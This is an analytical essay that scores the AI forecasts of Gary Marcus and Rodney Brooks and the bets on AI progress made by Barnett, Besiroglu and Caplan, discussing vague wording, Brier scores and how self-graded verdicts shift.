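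The word "modest" caused more trouble with adoption. Marcus replied that many corporations had *tried* AI, that a trial is not adoption, and that surveys kept finding disappointing returns. Several commenters agreed with him. Others cited surveys in which the use of AI at work was growing by 38% to 145% a year. These growth rates can't settle whether he was right, because a small number can double and still be small, and nobody could know by the end of 2024 which uses would last. It is also unclear whether Marcus meant that adoption would be modest and lasting, or that only a modest amount of it would last.

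Habryka's method made this worse. He took the opposite of "modest" to be adoption that was either very close to zero or among the fastest in US history, which leaves out everything in between, such as adoption that is quick but not record-breaking.

Marcus also predicted a range for the number of GPT-4-level models, and he clearly missed. He protested that there were only about two such models when he wrote the tweet and that his forecast had surprised people. A commenter replied that he would have won the point by writing "7 or more". Oddly, Habryka measured models by training computation, which put o1 and o3 at GPT-4's level, but then used the same two models as evidence of a massive advance. Even without OpenAI's reasoning models, though, Habryka's list has 17 models, which is above Marcus's range.

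If Marcus gave himself seven, his score is 3.75 points higher than Habryka's. The predictions about a massive advance, modest adoption and modest profits account for 2.9 of those points, or 77%. Anyone who reads those three as Marcus does, and accepts Habryka's other marks, gets a total of 6.15. Marcus's score can therefore range from under half marks to nearly full marks, depending on how a reader interprets a few undefined words.

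### Twenty-five predictions for 2025

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. At the end of the year he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. He didn't say which one had failed, and he gave no score for the medium- and low-confidence ones.

The table sorts all 25 predictions by how risky they were. The first row has predictions that things would stay roughly the same or continue in the same direction. The second has predictions that could easily have turned out wrong.

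| | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Little would change** | No AGI; no system solves more than four of the ten tasks; little or no profit from models; little US regulation; AI safety institutes lack legal power; unreliability; hallucinations; reasoning errors; no humanoid robot like Rosie, the housekeeper in *The Jetsons*; OpenAI previews products long before they are ready; few radiologists replaced; driverless cars in a modest number of cities; copyright lawsuits; rising power use; under 10% of workers replaced | Companies experiment but use AI only tentatively in production; OpenAI's video generator Sora still gets physics wrong | – |
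| **Could easily have been wrong** | AI agents far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | No technical moat, and models converge; few adopt o3; valuations start to fall; neurosymbolic AI much more prominent | A large cyberattack that relies on generative AI; no "GPT-5 level" model |
| **Three forecasts about o3, counted as one** | 1 | – | – |
| **Total** | **17** | **6** | **2** |

Fifteen of the seventeen high-confidence predictions belong in the first row. In nine of them, Marcus wrote that something will "continue". Some also overlap. A model that stopped hallucinating and making reasoning errors would be much more reliable, so the three predictions about hallucination, reasoning and reliability were likely to succeed or fail together.

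A safe prediction can still be worth making if somebody important disagrees with it. Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, Musk guessed that it would, and Marcus was right. Marcus also correctly predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue, but hardly anybody expected them to stop, and that prediction's success isn't evidence about deep learning.

One of the seventeen predictions was about agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Marcus counts it as correct. Whether it was depends on whether programming, where agents were most useful in 2025, is a "very narrow" use.

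The eight predictions he left out of his count had mixed results:

| Prediction | Confidence | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technical moat; US, Chinese and some European models converge | Medium | Partly right | OpenAI lost much of its lead, but European models did not catch up |
| Few companies and fewer consumers adopt o3 widely, because of price and robustness | Medium | Unclear | He set no threshold, and low use would also need to have the right cause |
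| Production use of AI stays tentative | Medium | Unclear | "Tentative" has the same problem as "modest" |
| Valuations of major AI companies may start to fall | Medium | Mostly wrong | Shares fell in some suppliers of computing power, not in the leading labs |
| Sora still gets physics wrong | Medium | Right | A few impossible videos are enough |
| Neurosymbolic AI becomes much more prominent | Medium | Partly right | Marcus himself said only that it was "starting to rise" |
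| A large cyberattack in which generative AI plays an important part | Low | Probably right | In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations |
| No model that people generally see as a huge leap in everything | Low | Right | GPT-5 came out and fell short of that |

Marcus wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year when valuations started to fall, a forecast that strictly speaking nothing could prove wrong. In December, Mind Matters (2025) reported that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen about 45% since October. It also noted that investors were punishing companies on the periphery because OpenAI and Anthropic were still private. Marcus has since admitted that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

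Marcus's low-confidence prediction about GPT-5 was arguably the best on his list. He wrote that the year might pass without an across-the-board leap "as judged by community consensus", and that models like o1 might improve mainly on tasks for which developers could generate good practice data. This was quite close to what happened, and many people had expected something more dramatic. The figure of sixteen out of seventeen excludes both this prediction and his clearest miss.

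### Why sixteen out of seventeen says little

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts given as probabilities. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a cautious forecaster gives a 95% chance to each of ten events that everyone else also considers 95% likely, and all ten happen. A bold forecaster gives a 60% chance to each of ten events that most people put at 20%, and six happen.

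| | Share of predictions that came true | Forecaster's Brier score | Score for repeating the common opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Bold | 60% | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The cautious forecaster has a perfect record and the better Brier score, but has told nobody anything new. Although the bold forecaster was wrong four times in ten, they still predicted the same events far better than common opinion did. Testing whether a forecaster knows something that others don't requires comparing the forecaster's probabilities with other people's on the same questions.

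Marcus stated "high confidence" without giving a probability. Sixteen out of seventeen is almost exactly what he should have expected if he meant 95%, but if he meant 70%, he was far too cautious. There is also no common opinion to compare him with on most of the list.

GPT-5 in 2024 shows what he may have lost by this. Somebody who trusted the market's 76% in January would have scored 0.58 on that question, while somebody who said 30% would have scored 0.09. If Marcus had published a number like that, he would have had clear evidence that he beat the crowd. (His actual prediction was somewhat easier, because a disappointing GPT-5 would also have counted as a success.)

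The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a much worse record than Marcus but a more informative one. It has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018 and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Of its ten forecasts in 2025 for the following twelve months, only two were hits and five partial hits.

Its writers also score their own predictions, and they don't score probabilities either. But each forecast is supposed to name an event, a threshold and a deadline, and they publish a reason for every verdict and never edit the original wording. They also try to predict unusual events, pointing out that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing".

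Many of their misses came from bad timing. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They marked this as a miss the following year, although it later happened. They have done especially badly on investment, with one hit, one partial hit and two misses in an analysis of their forecasts up to 2024.

Marcus has also misjudged investors. In his review of 2024 he said he had been "flat out wrong" to doubt that OpenAI would get another big funding round, let alone one that valued it at over $150 billion. He also admitted that he had overstated how disillusioned people would be with AI that year, and that misinformation had done less damage than he feared. It is therefore unfair to say that he never admits mistakes, but he made these admissions in a separate part of the review and they don't lower any of his scores.

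The only attempt to score everything Marcus has written is davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (March 2026), which had Claude and ChatGPT judge 2,218 claims from 474 of his posts. His specific, technical claims scored best. The problem is that language models were judging claims about language models, and no human had checked the verdicts. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored by frontpage, davegoldblatt conceded that this was circular and invited readers to check the data.

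One critic in that discussion accused Marcus of attaching indisputable claims, such as that language models make mistakes, to unfalsifiable prophecies, such as a coming crash. A total over 2,218 claims can't be used to test this accusation, because a remark about hallucinations counts as much as a forecast about the whole industry. It would be more work but much more useful to link claims into chains, as another commenter suggested, so that a true claim earns less credit when Marcus used it to support a false one.

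### The list for 2026

Marcus introduced his next list as "six or seven" predictions. He again predicted that AGI would not arrive in the coming year, and extended the prediction to 2027. He expected home robots to be "all demo and very little product", a view he shares with Rodney Brooks. He also expected work on neurosymbolic AI and world models (systems that represent how the world works) to escalate. Few people who follow the field would be surprised by any of these, but his predictions about politics and the stock market were riskier.

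Marcus predicted that a backlash against generative AI would grow and that AI would become an election issue for the first time in the November 2026 midterms. This was a good forecast. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) described how opposition to data centres affected important races while well-funded pro-AI groups struggled. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms.

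How much this affected the result is less clear. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published were AI "boosters". That is weak evidence, because Republicans in Congress tend to favour data centres anyway, and they lose for many reasons in a good year for Democrats. In Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), a Republican pollster said that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote. But opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Marcus had said that AI would be an issue, not that it would decide the election, so he was right.

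He also wrote that Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI. Like "could well be", this can't fail.

The prediction about the stock market is harder to score. Marcus wrote that 2025 "will be known as the year of the peak bubble" and that investors' excitement about Oracle that September would look in hindsight like the beginning of the end. He added that valuations might go up before they fell.

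Two days after the midterms, technology shares fell sharply. KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market* attributed the fall to fears that the Democrats would slow the building of data centres. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that the chip companies Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices fell 9% and 15%. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man* that he thought the bubble had finally popped. By 16 November, he said, Oracle was down about 61% since he had called "peak bubble" the previous September.

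Oracle's fall supports Marcus's prediction of a peak in 2025, but the figures he gave for Anthropic don't. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the company had been hoping to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion and had lost a quarter of its perceived value within weeks. If so, its value peaked in the autumn of 2026, not 2025. He could reply that he allowed for valuations to rise first, but then it is unclear what "peak" means. An economist interviewed by Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, had said "not yet" in January 2026 and put the chance of a bubble at 70% in November, which doesn't fit a 2025 peak either.

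Marcus had argued for years that AI companies lacked profits and a moat, and that investors would therefore eventually lose faith. Raw Story's *This 'utter failure' from Trump could 'stun the world' in 2026* describes a forecast he gave to Politico at the start of the year, in which the bubble burst and the public turned against AI. The fall in early November followed an election in which that backlash played a part, and he deserves credit for seeing both coming. But he also blamed the later losses on the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which he said he had not foreseen ("None of this was on my bingo card").

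It also matters how often Marcus had already announced the end of the AI bubble. In August 2023 he asked whether generative AI would turn out to be a dud. After GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, he wrote *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?* and answered "Hard to say". Rubin's *AI Reading List* includes Marcus's post of 26 December 2025, "The AI bubble is all over now, baby blue". Anyone who took that title literally would have sold almost a year before the November crash. Under the State of AI Report's rules, a forecast that comes true late counts as a miss.

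In the last item on his 2026 list, Marcus predicted that he would do worse than the year before, because the field had become more open to new ideas and was therefore harder to predict. That was sensible, since most of his other predictions were that current trends would continue. Oddly, it also means he earns a point if the rest of the list does badly.

Marcus had not scored the list by mid-November, and his earlier reviews came at the end of the year. The closest he has come so far is admitting, on 13 November, that he "didn't get *everything* right" and was really surprised by how long the high valuations had lasted. A week earlier, he had published five new predictions in *The markets dropped $2.5 trillion yesterday. What happens next?* (Marcus, 2026).

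## Rodney Brooks's scorecard since 2018

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, avoids one weakness of Marcus's lists by putting a year on nearly every forecast. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, so that people could hold him to them. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050 and has done so eight times. He says they have held up pretty well and that his main mistake was being too optimistic.

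Most of Brooks's predictions follow from the idea that a working demonstration is a long way from a product in wide use. His example was IPv6, an internet addressing system that engineers had defined by 1996 because the old one was running out of addresses. At the end of 2017, IPv6 carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the kind, though there was no technical obstacle to using it.

### How the scorecard works

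Brooks marked each forecast "no earlier than" a year (NET), "by" a year (BY) or "not in my lifetime" (NIML), which means not before 2050. Some forecasts have both a NET and a BY date. In his first review, Brooks (2019) said he would colour a date green if he was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic because the event happened sooner than he predicted, and blue if he was too optimistic.

These are all of his 2018 forecasts about robotics and AI, with his verdict or comment on each, some of it from the original post:

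| Forecast | Date | Brooks's verdict or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Academics grumble about the limits of deep learning | BY 2017 | Already happening when he wrote |
| Technical press reports those limits | BY 2018 | Right |
| Popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Not quite there in January 2020 |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | No way to know exactly when |
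| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right: LLMs, in 2023 |
| Press and researchers stop relying on the Turing test (passing for human in conversation) and Asimov's laws of robotics | NET 2022 | Right |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Very slow progress |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demo NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No lab demo yet |
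| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Right, called early |
| Robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house | Lab demo NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | No demo, and second date called early |
| Conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repetition | Lab demo NET 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic |
| AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
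| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| Robot that understands its own existence, or people's, as a six-year-old understands people | NIML | Open |

The table has 20 dates. Thirteen are NET, five are BY, one is NIML and one is a bare "2025".

### Forecasts that can fail in only one way

A "NET 2028" (no earlier than 2028) forecast fails if the event happens before 2028 and succeeds if it happens later, during that year or never. NIML (not in my lifetime) works the same way, with 2050 as the year. So 14 of the 20 dates for robotics and AI can fail only if progress is faster than Brooks expected, and eight of the 14 forecasts have no date by which anything must happen. Including cars and spaceflight, 42 of the 53 dates can fail only if progress is faster than expected.

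In 2018, someone asked Brooks on behalf of Metaculus whether his dates were the point at which he gave an event a 50% chance. Brooks replied that NET ("no earlier than") meant he was "100% sure" the event would not happen earlier, and that this would make him easy to score. Such predictions are easy to score, but a forecaster can be right simply by choosing an early year. For example, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that there would be no human colony on Mars before 2019.

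Brooks scores his "no earlier than" (NET) dates as lower limits but looks back on them as expectations. He now calls his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to mark them "not wrong" when the time comes. A lower limit can't be too optimistic, because it holds however late the event happens. In 2019 he said he might eventually add pale blue to NET forecasts that had turned green if the events still hadn't happened years later, which would at least show readers how far off the dates were.

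His record on the ten BY dates is more ordinary. He was right to worry in 2018, when he told a reader that his only worry was having used too many BYs. One date was 2017, which had already passed when he published the post on the first day of 2018, so it wasn't a forecast. He was right that the technical press would report limits of deep learning, that a private company would take people on a suborbital flight in 2018, and that a US rocket would put people into orbit by 2021. He was wrong that a second company would put people into orbit by 2022, since Boeing managed it only in 2024, and wrong about weekly suborbital tourist flights by 2026. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, also admitted to one "hot headed" AI forecast. This was almost certainly the one about the popular press and the end of deep learning, the only BY date in that table to fall due in 2020. Two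 BY dates are still open, and the last, for the "next big thing", is disputable.

Still, NET forecasts are a reasonable way to test Brooks's main claim, that other people expect things too soon. They are informative when those people have stated their expectations publicly, as many had. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) covers twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that Brooks had collected from industry executives in 2017. Eighteen had passed their deadlines and none had come true. Readers also told Brooks he was too pessimistic in predicting that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and one guessed 50% by 2030. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

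Most of the forecasts in the AI table are about robots, or about what journalists and investors will say. Hardly any are about what deep learning can do with language, images or mathematics. The main exception is the forecast for conversational agents, about which Brooks was fairly hopeful. In the same post he wrote that there would be no sudden general intelligence and that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". LLMs count against that claim because they handle a wide range of tasks, but he gave it no date and left it out of the tables, so it has never appeared on the scorecard.

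### Large language models as the "next big thing"

In January 2024 Brooks decided that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" had arrived in 2023, and that it was LLMs. But LLMs are a form of deep learning, and Brooks himself explains that they are built on the same sorts of networks, with many more layers.

Brooks's best defence is his 2018 reply to a reader called Yann, who had objected that the general idea of deep learning was "simply not going away". Brooks agreed, and said he had meant that the hype around it would burst and that AI would have "a new poster child" within a few years. He suggested testing this by whether applications to top graduate schools mentioned the new thing more often than deep learning. If the forecast was about public excitement, LLMs fit it well.

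But in that reply he also expected the new hype to be about "something different", and his later remarks suggest that he had another technique in mind. In 2019 Brooks described deep learning as the one thread among hundreds that had "popped", and expected another strain of research to be next. In January 2021 he classed GPT-3, an LLM, among the "overhyped stupidities". He has said that at the start of 2023 he still thought the next big thing might be neurosymbolic AI.

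His summary of the forecast has also changed. In January 2026 he recalled saying that "something new and big" would come along no earlier than 2023, and left out "beyond deep learning". He recalled saying too that the key paper already existed, and named *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the design behind LLMs in June 2017. In 2018 he had said only that papers about the new thing, whatever it would be, were already published. That claim could hardly have been wrong, because researchers publish tens of thousands of AI papers a year, as he pointed out in 2019.

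Brooks admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be LLMs, and that he was lucky with the year. The public already knew about ChatGPT in December 2022, a month too early for his prediction, but he judged that it became the big thing only during 2023.

This decision raises his score. Read literally, the forecast is still open until the end of 2027. Half credit seems fair, since he foresaw roughly when the next wave of excitement would come. But he has loosened the terms of his own forecast after the fact, much as Alexander did when he accepted robots in place of people.

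### What counts as a driverless taxi

Brooks predicted in 2018 that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. Brooks (2025) introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of giving his prediction a red mark. The category is for an achievement that looks like the one he said would take longer but isn't what everyone expected. Waymo's cars sometimes request help from remote staff, who don't steer but can, for example, tell a car to go around a parked truck.

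Brooks had already raised this objection in January 2019, so he did not make it up later to save the forecast. Every such service still had a safety driver on board when he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) refused to count Waymo's service in Chandler, Arizona, partly because a remote safety driver watched every ride. He also objected that Chandler was only the 84th largest city in the country and that the cars didn't run in the rain.

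However, advising a car now and then is different from operating it, and Brooks has applied his 2019 rule to both. In 2024 he assumed that Waymo relied on people as much as its rival Cruise did unless Waymo clearly said otherwise. In 2025 he put the rate at one intervention every mile or two. In a Hacker News thread about that year's scorecard, mirrored under the title *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), the user sashank_1509 had heard from friends that interventions were more than 100 miles apart. The user also complained that Brooks's standard was so "broad and ambiguous" that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it.

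Brooks had better arguments in his original wording. He specified arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, and Waymo sometimes leaves him half a block from home in the rain. He also wrote that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations, so he could have waited to see whether Waymo made money. He hardly needs the category of hemming and hawing for flying cars, his other example, because in 2018 he defined a flying car as something that can be driven anywhere a car can, and the electric helicopters that companies now call flying cars have no wheels.

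The new "hemming and hawing" mark can only help Brooks, because it applies to things that seem to have happened early, and a NET forecast fails when something happens early. In July 2026 Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, was open about the mark's purpose, writing of such cases that "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions".

In the same post, Brooks made it easier to refute his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He said he had meant "really driverless" but would now count services like Waymo's, in which a remote person can intervene, as long as no safety driver sits in the front. The prediction was still very likely to hold. Waymo had five cities in 2025 and was aiming for ten in 2026, so even if it met that target, it would have to quintuple its number of cities in 2027 to reach 50.

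Brooks used the looser definition where it didn't hurt his score, but not for the 2032 forecast. If he had used it there, he would probably have had to mark the forecast wrong or rely on the drop-off points. The forecast isn't among the 19 dates the post lists as still open, so he evidently regards it as settled, but he doesn't state the verdict.

One date in the tables is also inconsistent. In 2018 Brooks predicted that a first, more restricted driverless taxi service would arrive no earlier than 2022, and his reviews up to 2021 repeat that date. Later reviews give 2021, although he says he has never changed the wording. This is probably a copying mistake, and it doesn't affect his verdict.

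### Seven early verdicts

In July 2026 Brooks also ruled on seven forecasts before their dates had arrived:

| Forecast | Date | His reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 big US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo can't grow fast enough | Right |
| A major city bans human-driven cars from a sizeable area | NET 2027 | No city has considered it, except perhaps Singapore | Right |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | NET 2027 | Sales are not close | Right |
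| Robot that helps elderly people with several tasks | NET 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task | Right |
| Robot that delivers parcels into the house | NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration | Right |
| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | NET 2027 | Too few flights, and the main private buyer now runs NASA | Right |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | BY 2026 | Both companies have paused their flights | Too optimistic |

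All six "no earlier than" (NET) forecasts were correct, and the only "by" (BY) forecast was wrong. Brooks introduces his verdicts on the two spaceflight predictions by saying that unexpected events guarantee both were correct, but further down he concedes that he was too optimistic about the suborbital flights.

None of these calls looks reckless, but each was itself a forecast because he made it before the deadline, and he had little to gain from making them five or seventeen months early.

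The post also replaced the long tables in his yearly reviews with shorter ones that give only each forecast and its date, without his original comments or the notes he added each January. The new tables are easier to read on a phone, as he intended, but a reader who wants to know why he marked something right has to search eight older posts. From now on he will mention a 2018 forecast only when its date comes up.

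### Admissions and outside opinions

Brooks often admits mistakes. He has said that he was too optimistic about electric cars, parcel robots, care for the elderly and cargo on Mars, and that he "got suckered" by Tesla's promise that owners could hire out their cars as taxis. When nobody built special motorway lanes for driverless cars, he called his NET 2021 forecast only "technically correct", because he had thought such lanes were the way forward. He doesn't accept Covid as an excuse for anyone's missed deadline, because he thinks forecasters should allow for unexpected setbacks.

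Nearly all of these admissions support his general view, since he is saying that the world moved even more slowly than he had expected. The clearest case of something moving faster is the Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times by January 2026. Brooks says this growth surprised him, but he had made no forecast about it, so his scorecard has no red mark for it.

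Press coverage has been favorable. A column that Slashdot quoted in January 2023 called most of Brooks's predictions "spot-on", and the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) presented him as someone who could put technology promoters' promises in perspective. Both articles were about his own scorecard and did not grade his predictions independently. Another Hacker News user, qznc, suggested that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put it on an outside platform such as Metaculus. The person who wrote to Brooks in 2018 had proposed turning some of his predictions into questions there, so that other people could say how far they agreed. Their answers would also have shown how bold each of his NET dates was.

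### Five predictions for 2036

In January 2025, when few of the dates in his earlier predictions were still to come, Brooks promised new predictions that would provide "real meat" for scoring. He posted five that March and repeated them in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. They describe what will happen by 1 January 2036 but include no earlier dates or other numbers.

| Subject | What Brooks predicts | What would count against it |
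|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | The successful ones will imitate physical systems directly instead of running general programs | A general-purpose quantum computer that does valuable work, such as breaking internet encryption |
| Self-driving cars | Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether they succeed in the US or are abandoned | A rival that builds a large, lasting service |
| Humanoid robots | Their hands will stay "pathetic" compared with ours, and walking ones will stay unsafe near people without new kinds of mechanics | Robots in ordinary use that handle unfamiliar objects about as well as people do, or that walk safely among them with today's mechanics |
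| Neural computation | Several promising replacements for today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner | A clear winner, or no promising candidates |
| LLMs | Good deployments will depend on models that can explain which data led to which outputs, and on mechanisms that box them in | Reliable, widely used models that lack one or the other |

The prediction about neural computation has the best form because it can turn out wrong in two ways. Today's networks consist of units that multiply their inputs by adjustable weights, add up the results and pass the total through a simple function, a design from around 1960. Brooks thinks the cost of training and running such networks will push researchers to look for something better, but that ten years is too short for a clear winner to emerge. He would be wrong if no promising alternative turned up, or if one took over quickly. He would still need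 to define "clear".

The prediction about cars is weaker. Brooks names the companies that matter, but his prediction is consistent with either success or failure for the industry. He adds that the rate of human intervention will determine profits, which outsiders can't check while the companies don't publish that rate.

A refutation of Brooks's prediction about quantum computers would be easy to recognise but looks distant. According to Brooks, the largest number a digital quantum computer had factored by late 2024 had 35 bits. Common encryption relies on numbers with at least 1,024 bits. It is less clear what he would say if neither type of quantum computer became useful.

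"Pathetic" will be the hardest word to judge. Brooks has already said that robots' hands may improve markedly and still deserve it. When a reader asked him in 2018 for a test of dexterity, he joked that he would know a dexterous robot when he shook hands with it. He has since described things that people's hands can do and robots' can't, such as grasping objects they can't see and handling several small objects at once. Either would make a good test if he specified the objects and the time allowed. He also ridicules a robot company chief executive's claim that humanoids will be in 10% of US households by 2030, but he could have given a number of his own. If he is right that robots' hands will still be pathetic in 2036, his older forecast that dexterous hands will be generally available by 2040 will have only about four years left to come true.

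His prediction about LLMs combines two claims, that companies will make models explain themselves and that they will box models in, and one could prove true without the other. Brooks cites Google's Gemini, which now links to sources, as evidence for the first. A reader can use a link to check an answer, but it doesn't necessarily show which data led the model to produce that answer. The claim about boxing models in has better support so far. When Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the proof checker Lean tested every step, and nobody had to know which training data lay behind a given line. Brooks should score the two claims separately in 2036, because outside checks may make explanations unnecessary.

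## Bets and forecasts that sceptics lost, and new bets on jobs

Brooks and Marcus grade their own forecasts, whereas people who bet have an opponent who can dispute the result. Several people who doubted that AI was advancing quickly have made such bets. In 2022 the forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that AI would pass very few of seven tests, and both paid up before the deadline. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that AI would not get top marks in his exams, and a model got an A within three months. In February 2026 the writer Fredrik deBoer offered Alexander a bet about jobs, prices and inequality rather than AI's performance on tests.

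### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven conditions

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave AI a greater than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven conditions would be met. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and 3:1 odds in their own favour for 1 January 2030. The table lists each condition with Barnett's assessment of it from a later retrospective.

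| Condition | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed past 90% within a few years |
| A single training run that costs $1 billion or uses more than 10^30 operations | Computation was doubling every six months, which would be fast enough |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
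| Over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first try | Incorrect programs could pass the benchmark's checks |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold may be easier than he had been led to think |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes, unloads the dishwasher and stacks the dishes in a cabinet, at close to human speed | Probably still right |
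| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on 2030. Helm-Burger's side made sense only for someone more than 75% confident that the conditions would be met, and a commenter objected that the original post had claimed just 30%. Barnett replied that the conditions fell well short of AGI, so anyone who expected AGI soon should find them likely. He would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI could be imminent while machines still couldn't wash dishes, drive well or do mathematics word problems. Others found this easy to imagine, since an AI could do great damage through a computer without doing any physical tasks.

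Few of the many people on LessWrong with short timelines took the bet. This surprised one reader, who thought it was a good offer and wondered whether they believed what they said. Barnett thought that few of them had noticed how weak the benchmarks were. Another standard problem with betting on catastrophe is that winnings are worth little to somebody who expects the world to end.

That summer Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH, where the previous best had been 6.9%. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many were simple. He concluded mainly that the dataset was easy, "not that large language models turned out to be surprisingly good at math". People accuse critics of doing this, deciding that a test was easy once a machine has done well on it. But Barnett also lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to 50%. By December he had written, in *Updating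 my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022), that the barriers to human-level reasoning in language models were much weaker than he had believed.

Barnett conceded both bets in March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4. AI had not clearly met any of the conditions by then, but he thought he would now win only on a technicality. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, though Barnett doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. Besiroglu conceded that December.

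In his retrospective, Barnett said he was "quite shocked" by how badly he had reasoned about almost every condition, though he may have been too hard on himself about cars. About three years after the offer, one reader noted that the benchmark and mathematics conditions had all been met, but the two about the physical world, the dishwashing robot and Tesla's mistakes, had not.

### The olympiad forecast

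The gold medal also surprised some superforecasters, people with a proven record of successful prediction. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which a group of them gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025.

That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. One such miss proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. It looks worse because two other careful people, Barnett and Besiroglu, also underestimated progress on the same sort of test when they made their bet. Barnett thought he had been misled partly by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and former olympiad contestant, who may have exaggerated how hard it is to win a gold.

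The superforecasters at least gave a number and a date, so nobody needs to argue about what they meant. Williams doubts that superintelligence will arrive and transform the world within a few years, but he thinks the people who expect this have a better record on capabilities than many of their critics.

### Caplan's exams

Caplan, who teaches at George Mason University, wrote *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) just after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. He argued that new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time, and said that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like "a mass hysteria". A reader pointed out that someone who always follows this base rate will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters until it is too obvious to ignore.

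Barnett took the optimistic side this time. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, and will mark its answers as he would a student's. The AI gets one attempt at each exam. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A-minus on at least five of the six. Otherwise Caplan wins $500, which Barnett paid him in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an older one.

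Three months later a reader ran the original midterm through GPT-4. It scored 73 out of 100, the fourth-highest mark in the class, on an exam where 60 was enough for an A. GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what particular economists had argued and 17 out of 20 on a longer question about inflation and the minimum wage. It got only 3 out of 10 on whether licensing raises mechanics' wages, where Caplan said it had failed to apply basic supply and demand.

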